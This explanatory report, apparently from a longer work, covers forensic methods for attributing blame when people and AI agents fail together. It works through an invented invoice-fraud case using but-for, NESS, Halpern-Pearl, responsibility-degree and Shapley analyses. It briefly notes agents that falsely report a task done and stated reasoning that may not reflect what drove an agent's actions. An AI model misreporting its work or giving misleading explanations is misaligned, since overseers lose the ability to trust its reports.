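# Forensic Methods for Attributing Errors in Joint Human-AI Decisions

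## What investigators ask when people and automated systems fail together

When people and automated systems work together, forensic attribution means finding out what each contributed to a failure. Accident investigators have done this for decades with pilots and autopilots, and more recently with drivers and cars that steer themselves. Companies now face the same problem in offices because they give AI agents ordinary work such as paying bills and changing code. These agents are systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a task by taking actions through software. When an agent makes a mistake and a person lets it through, it is rarely obvious which of them the failure came from, or whether it even makes sense to pick one.

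A *joint decision* is an outcome that at least one person and at least one automated system produced, and that each could have changed. A doctor who reads a scan after software has marked it up is party to a joint decision, but a patient under anaesthetic during robotic surgery is not. A party that could have changed the outcome may still have made no difference to it. A party's *causal contribution* is the difference its act or omission made to the outcome, whether or not that party is to blame.

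### Who acts and who checks

Engineers have long used scales to describe how people and machines divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea vehicles to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use today. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An investigator can use fewer categories, because what matters after a failure is where the person had a chance to change the outcome.

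In the simplest arrangement, the system advises and a person decides, as when a loan officer sees a risk score and then grants or refuses the loan. The person has one identifiable moment to catch an error, but the advice may already have shaped the judgment meant to check it. People agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research.

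Alternatively, the system acts and the person supervises, as a driver does while the car keeps its lane. The person can step in at any time, but may have only a second or two when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more the machine does, the more operators' skill and awareness decay, so they are least ready when they must intervene. In the most extreme form of this arrangement, Feng and colleagues' observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. If the harm is complete before anyone could reach the switch, the observer was not party to a joint decision, though whoever started the system may have been.

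The most important arrangement for agents is delegation, in which a person hands over a task, the agent carries it out, and the person approves some of the steps. The value of an approval depends on whether anyone read the request. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver's role. The best measurement of it comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read them. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session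 and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures in support of replacing the human approver with an automatic check, and testers in a mock-up have less to lose than people protecting their own files, so the 13.6% can't be assumed to apply to a payments office. Anthropic also reports that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but 3% of single commands, which may be more useful to an investigator. People do read some requests, then, and it matters what a request looked like and how many came before it. Showing the approver more information does not reliably help. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work against a long list of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display let them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did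 not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

The same software can also move between arrangements during a single job. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and the automatic check returns control to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An investigator therefore has to establish which arrangement was in force when the failure occurred, and can't infer it from the product's name.

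### Four questions

After a failure people ask:

1. What happened?
2. What caused it?
3. Who was responsible for preventing it?
4. Who should pay, or be punished?

These are easy to confuse, partly because English uses "responsible" for everything on the list except the plain facts. *Hart on Responsibility* examines a story that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used to show this. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The word first means that he had a duty, then that he caused the loss.

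*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that go with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. Under this scheme, a party is causally responsible if it was a cause, even if it was not the only or most important one. The Edinburgh Declaration phrases such senses of responsibility as questions, and its question for role-responsibility is whose duty it was to do something. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) uses the declaration's definitions to discuss civilian harm by military teams of people and AI.

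They also hold that an AI system can be a cause but cannot be liable or morally responsible, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. The philosophy is open to dispute, but investigators who begin with blame have no way to account for the machine's contribution, and are likely to attribute it to the person most closely involved.

Establishing what caused a failure only partly settles who is to blame and who must pay. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability, which is a good reason to establish it first. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, allows an exception, because the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they did not cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Someone can also cause harm without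 being to blame. For example, a driver whose sound, well-maintained brakes fail without warning is part of the cause of the crash but may deserve no blame.

Investigators use forensic methods to establish what happened and what caused it, and the rest of this report covers those two questions. They treat duties as facts about what each party was supposed to do, because a failure to act is an omission only if people had reason to expect the act. Courts, insurers and employers decide who pays and who is punished. Accident boards separate cause from blame in much the same way, and formal tests of causation give the word "cause" a more exact meaning than it has had so far.

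### How a language-model agent works

An agent is built around a *model*, a program that takes in text and produces more text but cannot itself open a file or send a payment. Ordinary software called the *scaffold* assembles the model's input, carries out the actions that the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the field's vocabulary as still unsettled.

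1. The scaffold puts together a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and some facts about the computer.
2. The model receives this text as *tokens*, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, and produces new tokens one after another.
3. If the new tokens amount to a *tool call*, such as a request to print the description file, the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
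4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user in place of a tool call.

"The agent deleted the file" is shorthand for two events. The model requested the deletion and the scaffold performed it, and the fault may lie in either.

A model's *context* is the text it receives on a given pass. Codex resends the whole history each time, so the context at any step, together with what the model learned in training, is all the information the model had. Investigators can rarely identify everything a person knew when making a decision. But the context can be hard to recover. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted version. The model's reasoning is also returned to the user's machine as a readable summary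 with an encrypted block attached. An investigator with every file on that machine may still be unable to read some of the information the model used.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the *transcript* of an agent's run as its complete record, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

Running an agent again on the same input can produce a different transcript. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call later.

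Engineers can reduce the software's randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but users can still get different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The server's workload can therefore change which of two nearly equal tokens the software picks. Thinking Machines Lab also shows how to rewrite the arithmetic so that batch size doesn't affect the result, but an investigator cannot assume that the operator had done so.

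On long tasks, results vary widely between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and solved 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. Runs can also reach the same outcome through different sequences of actions, or trajectories, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of outcome and consistency of trajectory separately.

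### An invented case: the supplier payment

The case below is invented, and later sections return to it.

> *The Supplier Payment*: A company uses an AI agent to prepare payments to its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and emails, fills in a payment form and passes it to a clerk, who approves or rejects it. The company's quota gives the clerk 20 seconds for each payment. One day a forger, posing as a regular supplier, emails the company to say that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The agent puts that number on the form for the supplier's next invoice. The clerk approves the payment, and the company loses $80,000.

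The fraud is plausible. It is a form of business email compromise, which caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign of more than a million emails, apparently written with AI help, that impersonated executives and told accounts departments to pay invoices of nearly $50,000.

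The standard defence, which costs little, is to confirm any change of account details through a second channel, as IC3's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* tells businesses to do. IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* recommends that companies require such checks as policy, have staff phone whoever sent the request, and consider two sign-offs on transfers. In the invented case, nobody phoned the supplier.

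| Party | What it had to go on | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The forged email and the invoice in its context; the old account number one tool call away, in the company's supplier register | Looked up the register, marked the account number as changed, or stopped and asked |
| Clerk | A form with the supplier's name, the amount and the new account number, and no sign that the number had changed; 20 seconds | Opened the email or the register, phoned the supplier on a known number, or rejected the payment |
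| Company | Its own quota, the design of the form, the agent's instructions, and public warnings about this kind of fraud | Required a phone call for every changed account, shown the old number beside the new one, demanded a second sign-off, or allowed more time |

The forger also caused the loss, and the police will look for that person. But every row of the table contains something that would probably have prevented the loss, so "the clerk approved it" and "the agent fell for a forged email" can both be true without explaining it. The company's row is the easiest to overlook because its choices came long before the payment and may not appear in the transcript of the run. Those choices also affected how practical the clerk's alternatives were. At 20 seconds a payment, a five-minute phone call uses up the time for fifteen others.

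### Records, re-enactment and testimony

*Records* are one of three kinds of evidence that an investigator of the payment would have. They include the transcript, the email, the form and the time of the approval. Records can be incomplete or wrong. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says at the end of a transcript that a flight is booked, but the database may hold no reservation.

*Re-enactment* means running the agent again, or giving a clerk the same form and the same 20 seconds. A second run may differ from the first by chance alone. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, results varied between repeated runs on 18% to 46% of the same 50 tasks, depending on the model.

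*Testimony* is the clerk's account of what happened and any explanation the agent gives of its own actions. People can stop checking without noticing at the time, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

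## When an act counts as a cause, and how large a share it has

The simplest test of causation is the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) writes that this is perhaps the test courts use most in injury cases, and traces the idea back to Hume.

To apply the but-for test to the supplier payment, an investigator changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. If the agent had put the supplier's old account number on the form, the clerk would still have approved the payment, and the money would have reached the supplier. If the agent had made its mistake but the clerk had rejected the form, no money would have left the company. The agent's error and the clerk's approval were therefore both but-for causes of the loss, and the test does not rank them. The forger's email was also a but-for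 cause, as was the company's failure to require a phone call, provided that the supplier would have picked up.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different, and it is only as clear as the description of that thing. The loss would not have happened if the clerk had not approved the payment, but it might have happened even if the clerk had been careful, because the form gave no sign that the number had changed and the clerk had 20 seconds. In *Causation*, a survey by an American and a German legal scholar, Wright and Puppe (2016) hold that the law requires a link between the injury and the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct, not just the conduct as a whole. An investigator can ask whether the approval caused the loss and whether the carelessness did, but shouldn't report the answer to one question as the answer to the other. That mistake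 is easy to make with approvals, since nearly every approval is a but-for cause of whatever it released.

### Where the but-for test fails

Wright and Puppe use the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house. Each fire was big enough to destroy the house alone, so neither is a but-for cause, and the destruction seems to have no cause. The same problem arises when a company lets either of two clerks release a payment and both approve a forged one. Each clerk can truthfully say that the payment would have gone out without their approval.

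Pre-emption is a different problem. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her. Again, neither act passes the but-for test. This time, though, nobody doubts that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. A repaired test has to count both fires as causes in the earlier case, but only Suzy's throw in this one.

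Defenders of the but-for test often reply that Suzy's throw was necessary for the bottle to break at that exact moment. Wright and Puppe object that this builds the cause into the description of the injury. Describing an injury as "the destruction of the house by two fires" makes both fires necessary, but the same method would make a victim's hat a cause of any injury described as "an injury to a person wearing a hat".

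Omissions are the hardest case and probably the most common in human-AI failures, where each party's mistake is usually a failure to check something. In the textbook example, based on the 1928 Alabama case *Saunders*, a rental company fails to maintain a car's brakes, the driver never presses the pedal, and the car hits a pedestrian. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have been enough alone to stop the car. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a letter to other legal scholars, Wright (2025) admits that he and others had misdescribed the case for years, and that the court had found too little evidence that the brakes were defective. He now thinks that if they were defective, the defect was a cause and the driver's inaction was not, since "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." He had previously given priority to the driver, because braking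 starts at the pedal. Wright changed his mind after forty years of work on causation, so investigators should not expect cases with two omissions to be easy.

The same letter discusses a crash in Florida, in which a Tesla driver bent down to pick up a dropped phone and sped into a T-intersection. The car could not ensure that the driver watched the road, and pressing the accelerator overrode its automatic braking. A jury held both Tesla and the driver liable, and Wright agrees that both were causes. The plain but-for test is enough here, because the crash would not have happened if the car had braked by itself, or if the driver had been looking and had time to stop. Tesla's failure to make the driver watch the road passes the test only if he would then have seen the intersection and braked in time.

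### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Wright proposed his own fix in 1985, building on work by Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré. Under his test, a condition was a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (*NESS*), meaning a set of conditions that actually held and together were enough to produce the outcome. An investigator can apply the test in three steps.

1. List the conditions that actually held.
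2. Choose some of them that together were enough for the outcome.
3. Remove any that the set can do without. Each one left is a cause.

With the two clerks, one sufficient set contains the morning clerk's approval, the forged number on the form and the money in the account, but not the afternoon clerk's approval. Without the morning approval, that set is no longer sufficient, so the morning approval was a cause. The afternoon approval was also a cause, because it is necessary in the set that contains it instead of the morning approval. Both approvals count as causes even though the outcome would have happened with only one of them.

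The test also works where no single act is enough. If three directors vote for a harmful decision that needs two votes, no single vote is necessary or sufficient. But any two votes are sufficient together, and each is necessary to that pair, so all three votes are causes.

The test also handles pre-emption correctly. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, the second is not a cause, because any set of conditions in which it would be enough to destroy the house must include a house still standing when it arrives. Wright and Puppe give the example of someone who drinks a poison with no antidote but is beheaded by an attacker before it takes effect. The poison did not cause the death, even though it would have been fatal, because the process by which it kills never finished.

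So "sufficient" here means that a causal process ran to completion, not just that the conditions were enough to guarantee the result. To judge this, an investigator must already know how such processes run. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop the mathematics of causation, complained that the language of logical necessity and sufficiency cannot express this. Beckers (2020) replies in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that Pearl's own equations can express Wright's idea.

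The test's inventors also disagree about one kind of case. Suppose a payment needs two points to go through, the agent's approval carries two points and the clerk's carries one, and both approve. Wright would call the clerk's approval a cause, because one can describe the agent's contribution as "at least one point" and build a set of conditions that needs the clerk's point to reach two. Puppe would not, because the agent's two points were enough and the clerk's added nothing. Cases like this will arise when a company gives its software more weight than its staff.

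### The Halpern-Pearl definition

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Some values come from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. Each equation works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program. If fire depends on lightning, setting "fire" to 1 by hand does not create lightning. To compute a counterfactual, one replaces a single equation with a fixed value and solves the others again.

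For the supplier payment, let *A* be 1 if the agent puts the forged number on the form, *C* be 1 if the clerk approves, and *L* be 1 if the company loses the money. The loss requires both acts, so *L* = min(*A*, *C*). Each act passes the but-for test, because setting either *A* or *C* to 0 makes *L* 0.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in such models in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They applied the but-for test while supposing that something else had been different, which they called a *contingency*. If lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start a forest fire, the fire depends on the lightning once we suppose that there was no match. Further conditions limit which contingencies are allowed. Without them, we could suppose that Suzy never threw, and Billy's throw would count as a cause. These conditions are intricate, and critics kept finding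 examples where they led to the wrong result.

Halpern (2015) proposed a simpler version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The act and the outcome must both have happened. The investigator may then apply the but-for test while holding any other facts at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, or "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.

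In an example of pre-emption, a company's software releases a payment on the first approval it receives and ignores later ones. The morning clerk approves a forged payment at ten, and the afternoon clerk approves it at two. The morning clerk's approval releases the payment, but the afternoon clerk's would have released it if the morning clerk had not approved it.

| | Morning clerk approves | Afternoon clerk approves | Release on morning approval | Release on afternoon approval | Loss |
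|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the morning approval | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the afternoon release frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the afternoon approval | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The morning approval fails the plain but-for test, because without it the software would have acted on the afternoon approval. It still counts as a cause, because the software released nothing on the afternoon approval, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the morning approval, the loss disappears. The afternoon approval was not a cause, because removing it doesn't prevent the loss, whichever facts we hold fixed. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's throw corresponds to the morning approval, and the fact to hold fixed is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

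When the two approvals count equally and at the same moment, the 2015 version somewhat awkwardly treats the pair as the cause and each approval as only *part* of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts. In the simplest model of the rental car case, the bad brakes and the driver's failure to brake are likewise each part of a cause, and neither has priority. This differs from both Wright's original view and his later one.

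Whether an act counts as a cause, and how large a share it has, depends on the model. If the table above had no columns for the releases, nothing in it would distinguish the two clerks. Halpern counts this dependence as an advantage, because it moves the dispute to which model describes the world better. It is also a danger, because only variables in the model can be causes. A model of lung cancer with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused it. If investigators model the payment with an agent and a clerk but leave out the quota, they won't identify the quota as a cause, however careful they are with the equations. The same is true of anything they treat as background. Halpern suggests that the legal distinction between a cause and a mere condition, such as the oxygen in a fire, may depend on what the model treats as background.

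Nobody has proved that any of these definitions is the right one, and Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to do so. Structural equations alone may not be enough. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) repairs what it calls a serious defect in the Halpern-Pearl definition by adding assumptions about what normally happens. It also gives conditions under which a test modelled on NESS agrees with that definition, and all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet them. An act that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and under Beckers's formalisation of NESS. The more complex definitions are for cases with a backup, which may be a second approver, a second fault, or a person who would have made the same mistake.

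### When the machine's advice causes the person's error

In the examples so far, the parties act separately, and the lightning has no influence on the arsonist. In a joint decision, however, the person often acts on what the machine has produced. For example, the clerk's approval depends on how the form looks, and the agent filled it in.

Suppose software marks a scan as clear and a doctor who then reads it agrees, although she would have seen the tumour if she had read the scan alone. The tumour would have been found if the software had been right or if the doctor had disagreed with it, so each error made the full difference to the outcome. An investigator cannot add the two contributions together, because the doctor's error is partly an effect of the software's.

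An investigator can also easily miss the software's contribution by holding fixed the doctor's verdict, through which the software's mark harmed the patient. If the verdict stays at "clear" when the mark is changed to "tumour", the patient still goes untreated, so the mark appears harmless. The Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this mistake because it requires only one suitable choice of facts to hold fixed, and the investigator may choose to hold none fixed.

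AI's influence may leave no trace in the finished decision. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper, cites findings that AI may have little influence on the general direction of a piece of work and more on small decisions along the way, which users do not always recognise.

One argument avoids all this difficulty by holding that the clerk alone caused the loss, a conclusion that benefits anyone who sells agents. The agent only supplied a form, and the clerk, an adult with a job to do and the power to refuse, freely chose what to do with it. On this view, free choices are not effects in the way that burned houses are, so the causal chain from the agent ends at the clerk.

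Whether someone's conduct caused a harm is a separate question from whether they are legally responsible for it. The law sometimes releases a wrongdoer when the harm occurred only because some highly unexpected cause intervened. But Wright and Puppe class this as a limit on legal responsibility, which a court reaches only after finding or assuming that the wrongdoer's conduct was a cause. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often follow, used to put both issues under "legal causation" and now separates "factual causation" from "scope of liability". A careless approval is also not highly unexpected, since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a plainly dangerous command through.

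The form can be a cause of the clerk's choice even if the clerk chose freely. If the clerk would have rejected a form that showed the old number beside the new one, the choice depended on what the form showed, and that dependence is enough for a causal claim.

In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, which the person did, and about the same events with the roles reversed. They judged the person more causal than the AI in both cases. This fits the argument that a human choice ends the causal chain, but it could equally reflect a habit of picking the human regardless of role, which investigators should correct for.

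One version of the objection succeeds. If the clerk would have entered the forged number without the agent's help, for example because the forger's email also went to the clerk, then the agent's error made no difference to whether the loss occurred. But this requires evidence of what that clerk would likely have done.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under all of these definitions, an act either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also give each act a *degree of responsibility* from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the act was not a cause, and otherwise 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act alone. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote has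 a degree of responsibility of 1.

If two clerks approve a payment and either approval is enough to release it, each approval becomes decisive only when the other is removed, so *k* is 1 and each approval scores 1/2. If the company requires both approvals, each is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. In the supplier payment, the agent's error and the clerk's approval also score 1 each.

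The scores add up to 2 because they measure how close each party came to being able to prevent the loss alone, not each party's share of it. A stricter approval rule can therefore raise everyone's score. Suppose that a company requires five people to approve every large payment, and all five approve a forgery. Each scores 1, because any one of them could have stopped the payment by refusing. If one approval had been enough and all five had still approved, each would score 1/5.

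The responsibility score, like the judgment of causation, depends on the model. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Her score for breaking the bottle is 1/2 in a crude model and 1 in a better one that represents whose rock hits first. It returns to 1/2 if one refuses to consider a world in which Billy, who never misses, misses.

"Responsibility" is also a misleading name, since the score ignores intentions and knowledge. Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, which averages the responsibility score over all the situations the party thought possible. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman's responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly,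 a clerk who had no reason to suspect a forgery could have a responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame close to 0. A lawyer might answer that the clerk *should* have suspected one, and the degree of blame can also be calculated from the beliefs the clerk should have had.

There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's score matches ordinary judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes a group game in which players counted triangles. The score predicted how people assigned responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did, and better than how far off each player's count was. This agreement with people's judgments doesn't show that the score measures anything in the accident.

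### Shares that add up

Employers and insurers often want percentages, so the shares must add up to the whole. A common tool is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in cooperative game theory. The calculation starts by assuming that every party behaved properly. It then adds the parties' failures one at a time and assigns each party the resulting increase in the probability of loss. These amounts depend on the order in which the failures are added, so each party's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders.

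Suppose a forged email has arrived and the chances of losing the money are as follows. The case and the figures are invented.

| Who falls below the standard | Probability of loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| The agent only | 0.10 |
| The clerk only | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the agent fails first, it adds 0.10 and the clerk then adds 0.80. If the clerk fails first, the clerk adds 0.01 and the agent then adds 0.89.

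- Agent: (0.10 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.495
- Clerk: (0.80 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.405

The two shares add up to 0.90, so the agent gets 55% of the total and the clerk 45%.

This result rests mostly on convention, though it looks precise. The agent's failure by itself accounts for 0.10 and the clerk's for 0.01. The other 0.79, or 88% of the total, appears only when both fail. The formula splits that part equally as a rule of fairness, and no fact about the payment makes half the right proportion.

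The shares also depend on what counts as "careful", even when the payment is the same. In the table above, it might mean that the clerk opens the email or the supplier register. If it means only reading the form, which shows nothing wrong, a careful clerk will miss most forgeries, and the probability of loss when only the agent fails rises to, say, 0.80. If it means phoning the supplier, that probability falls to 0.01.

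The company, whose quota and form have so far been part of the background, can be added as a third party. Suppose that a company meeting its own standard would have had someone else phone the supplier about every changed account. The probability of loss would then have been 0.10 if both the agent and the clerk failed, and 0 if only one of them did. The company's failure alone causes no loss, and when it fails along with others, the figures in the table apply. With three parties, there are now six orders to average over.

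Finally, the calculation treats the two failures as separate events, but one may cause the other. If the agent's tidy form makes the clerk careless whenever the agent errs, then the agent's failure also causes the clerk's, and raises the probability of loss from 0 to 0.90 in one step.

| Version | Agent | Clerk | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.495 (55%) | 0.405 (45%) | |
| Clerk need only read the form | 0.845 (94%) | 0.055 (6%) | |
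| Clerk must phone the supplier | 0.45 (50%) | 0.45 (50%) | |
| Company added | 0.33 (37%) | 0.285 (32%) | 0.285 (32%) |
| Agent's error makes the clerk careless | 0.895 (99%) | 0.005 (1%) | |

The clerk's share ranges from 1% to 50% across the rows, even though the clerk did the same thing in each. A statement like "the clerk was 45% responsible" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which parties were in the calculation, what standard each had to meet, and whether one failure could cause another. The same is true of a jury's percentages. Investigators would do better to publish the four probabilities and their reasons for them, because readers can calculate the shares from the probabilities but not the other way round.

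### Errors the person would have made anyway

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also object that Shapley values may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They propose a rule for systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. The rule compares each error with what would have happened if the person had decided every case. An error is *avoidable* if the person alone would have got the case right, and *inevitable* if not.

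| Type of error | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | Either | The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking |
| Inevitable | Yes | The person |

Their worked example is diagnosing pneumonia from a set of 5,863 chest X-rays. A simple neural network played the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, played the doctor. The "doctor" alone had an F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, of 0.896, and the combined system scored 0.831. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had asked for help with only two of the 85. The rule therefore attributes two errors to the human and the other 156 to the AI and its designers. Since no human took part, these numbers show how the rule assigns errors but are no guide to real doctors.

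The 83 inevitable errors for which the AI did not ask for help are the contentious ones. Qi and colleagues hold the AI responsible for them even though asking would have changed nothing. They concede that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that an AI ought always to consider asking, whether or not it would help in the particular case. That is a claim about duty, and it doesn't show that the failure to ask caused the errors.

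The same verdict can be defended on causal grounds, however. These 83 errors have the same structure as the Suzy and Billy case. The AI's wrong diagnosis reached the patient, while the doctor's would have done so only if the AI had handed over the case. If we hold fixed the fact that the doctor issued no diagnosis, the AI's decision to go ahead alone counts as a cause. More simply, there would have been no error if the AI had read the X-ray correctly. "Inevitable" here means only that handing the case over would not have helped, which is a much weaker claim than the word suggests.

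A more serious objection, at least for the supplier payment, is that the rule doesn't properly account for misleading advice. Suppose the AI asks the doctor for help but shows her its own wrong reading, and she follows it, though she would have been right without it. The rule defines this error as avoidable and assigns it to the AI and its designers on the ground that asking for help would have prevented it, even though the AI did ask. The clerk sees every form the agent fills in, and so always runs the same risk of being misled. A case study that uses an image classifier in place of the doctor can't show how often this misleads people.

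### Long sequences of decisions

An agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, and each party's actions depend on what the others did before. Qi and colleagues leave such sequences to future work, but Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) had already studied them in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In the model named in the title, several parties act in turn, each sees only part of the situation, and chance affects what happens next.

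To compute counterfactuals, Triantafyllou and colleagues rewrite every chance event as a fixed rule plus a random input. An investigator can then keep all the random inputs, change one action, and work out how the rest of the sequence would have gone. But different rules can fit the same probabilities and give different answers about what would have happened. Even knowing exactly how often a clerk approves a type of form doesn't settle what the clerk would have done with a particular one if an earlier action had been different. They choose a family of rules that excludes one kind of implausible answer, but the probabilities alone can't show that those rules are correct.

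They also show that the Halpern-Pearl definition can go wrong when parties react to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin, who poisons the coffee only after seeing the antidote go in, then adds the poison, and the victim survives. The definition lets us hold the poisoning fixed while removing the antidote. The victim then dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. The same problem arises in an office where a clerk always phones the supplier when the agent marks an account as changed. If the agent didn't mark the account and the clerk didn't phone, it makes no sense to test the effect of adding the mark while assuming the clerk still wouldn't phone.

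Assumptions about what is normal can resolve the bodyguard case, but Triantafyllou and colleagues found other sequences where such assumptions don't help. They therefore wrote a new definition that accounts for the conditions under which each party acts, and compared it with earlier definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. In games with 12 actions, the Halpern-Pearl definition usually violated their new requirement for at least two actions, and the but-for test usually did so for at least three. Correcting this and a related fault changed the players' responsibility scores. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

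Their methods also fix a loophole in Chockler and Halpern's score that lets an agent lower its score by making more mistakes. Under Chockler and Halpern's score, an agent that makes one decisive error scores 1 for it, but an agent that makes two errors, each enough to lose the money, scores only 1/2 for each, because correcting one would not have helped.

Searching a long run for causes takes a lot of computing because any combination of actions might be a cause. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising combinations, and then score the causes they find by Chockler and Halpern's method. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) expresses the question of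 how the outcome would have changed in a formal logic, so that a program can check the answer, and shows that this check is in principle no harder than for an existing logic of the same kind. It also examines how agents should act if they know someone will attribute responsibility afterwards.

These methods require each party's policy, meaning how likely it was to take each action given what it knew. A simulated card player's policy is in its code. Investigators can estimate an AI agent's policy by running the agent many times on the same input, but nobody has the clerk's policy.

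## How accident boards reach a finding of cause

Accident boards are public agencies that investigate crashes to prevent more of them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the more significant accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. For each, it determines a *probable cause*, a formal statement of what led to the accident, usually followed by contributing factors.

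### From wreckage to recommendations

An investigation usually has seven steps:

1. *Secure the evidence.* Investigators document the scene, take custody of recording devices, and collect phone, medical and maintenance records.
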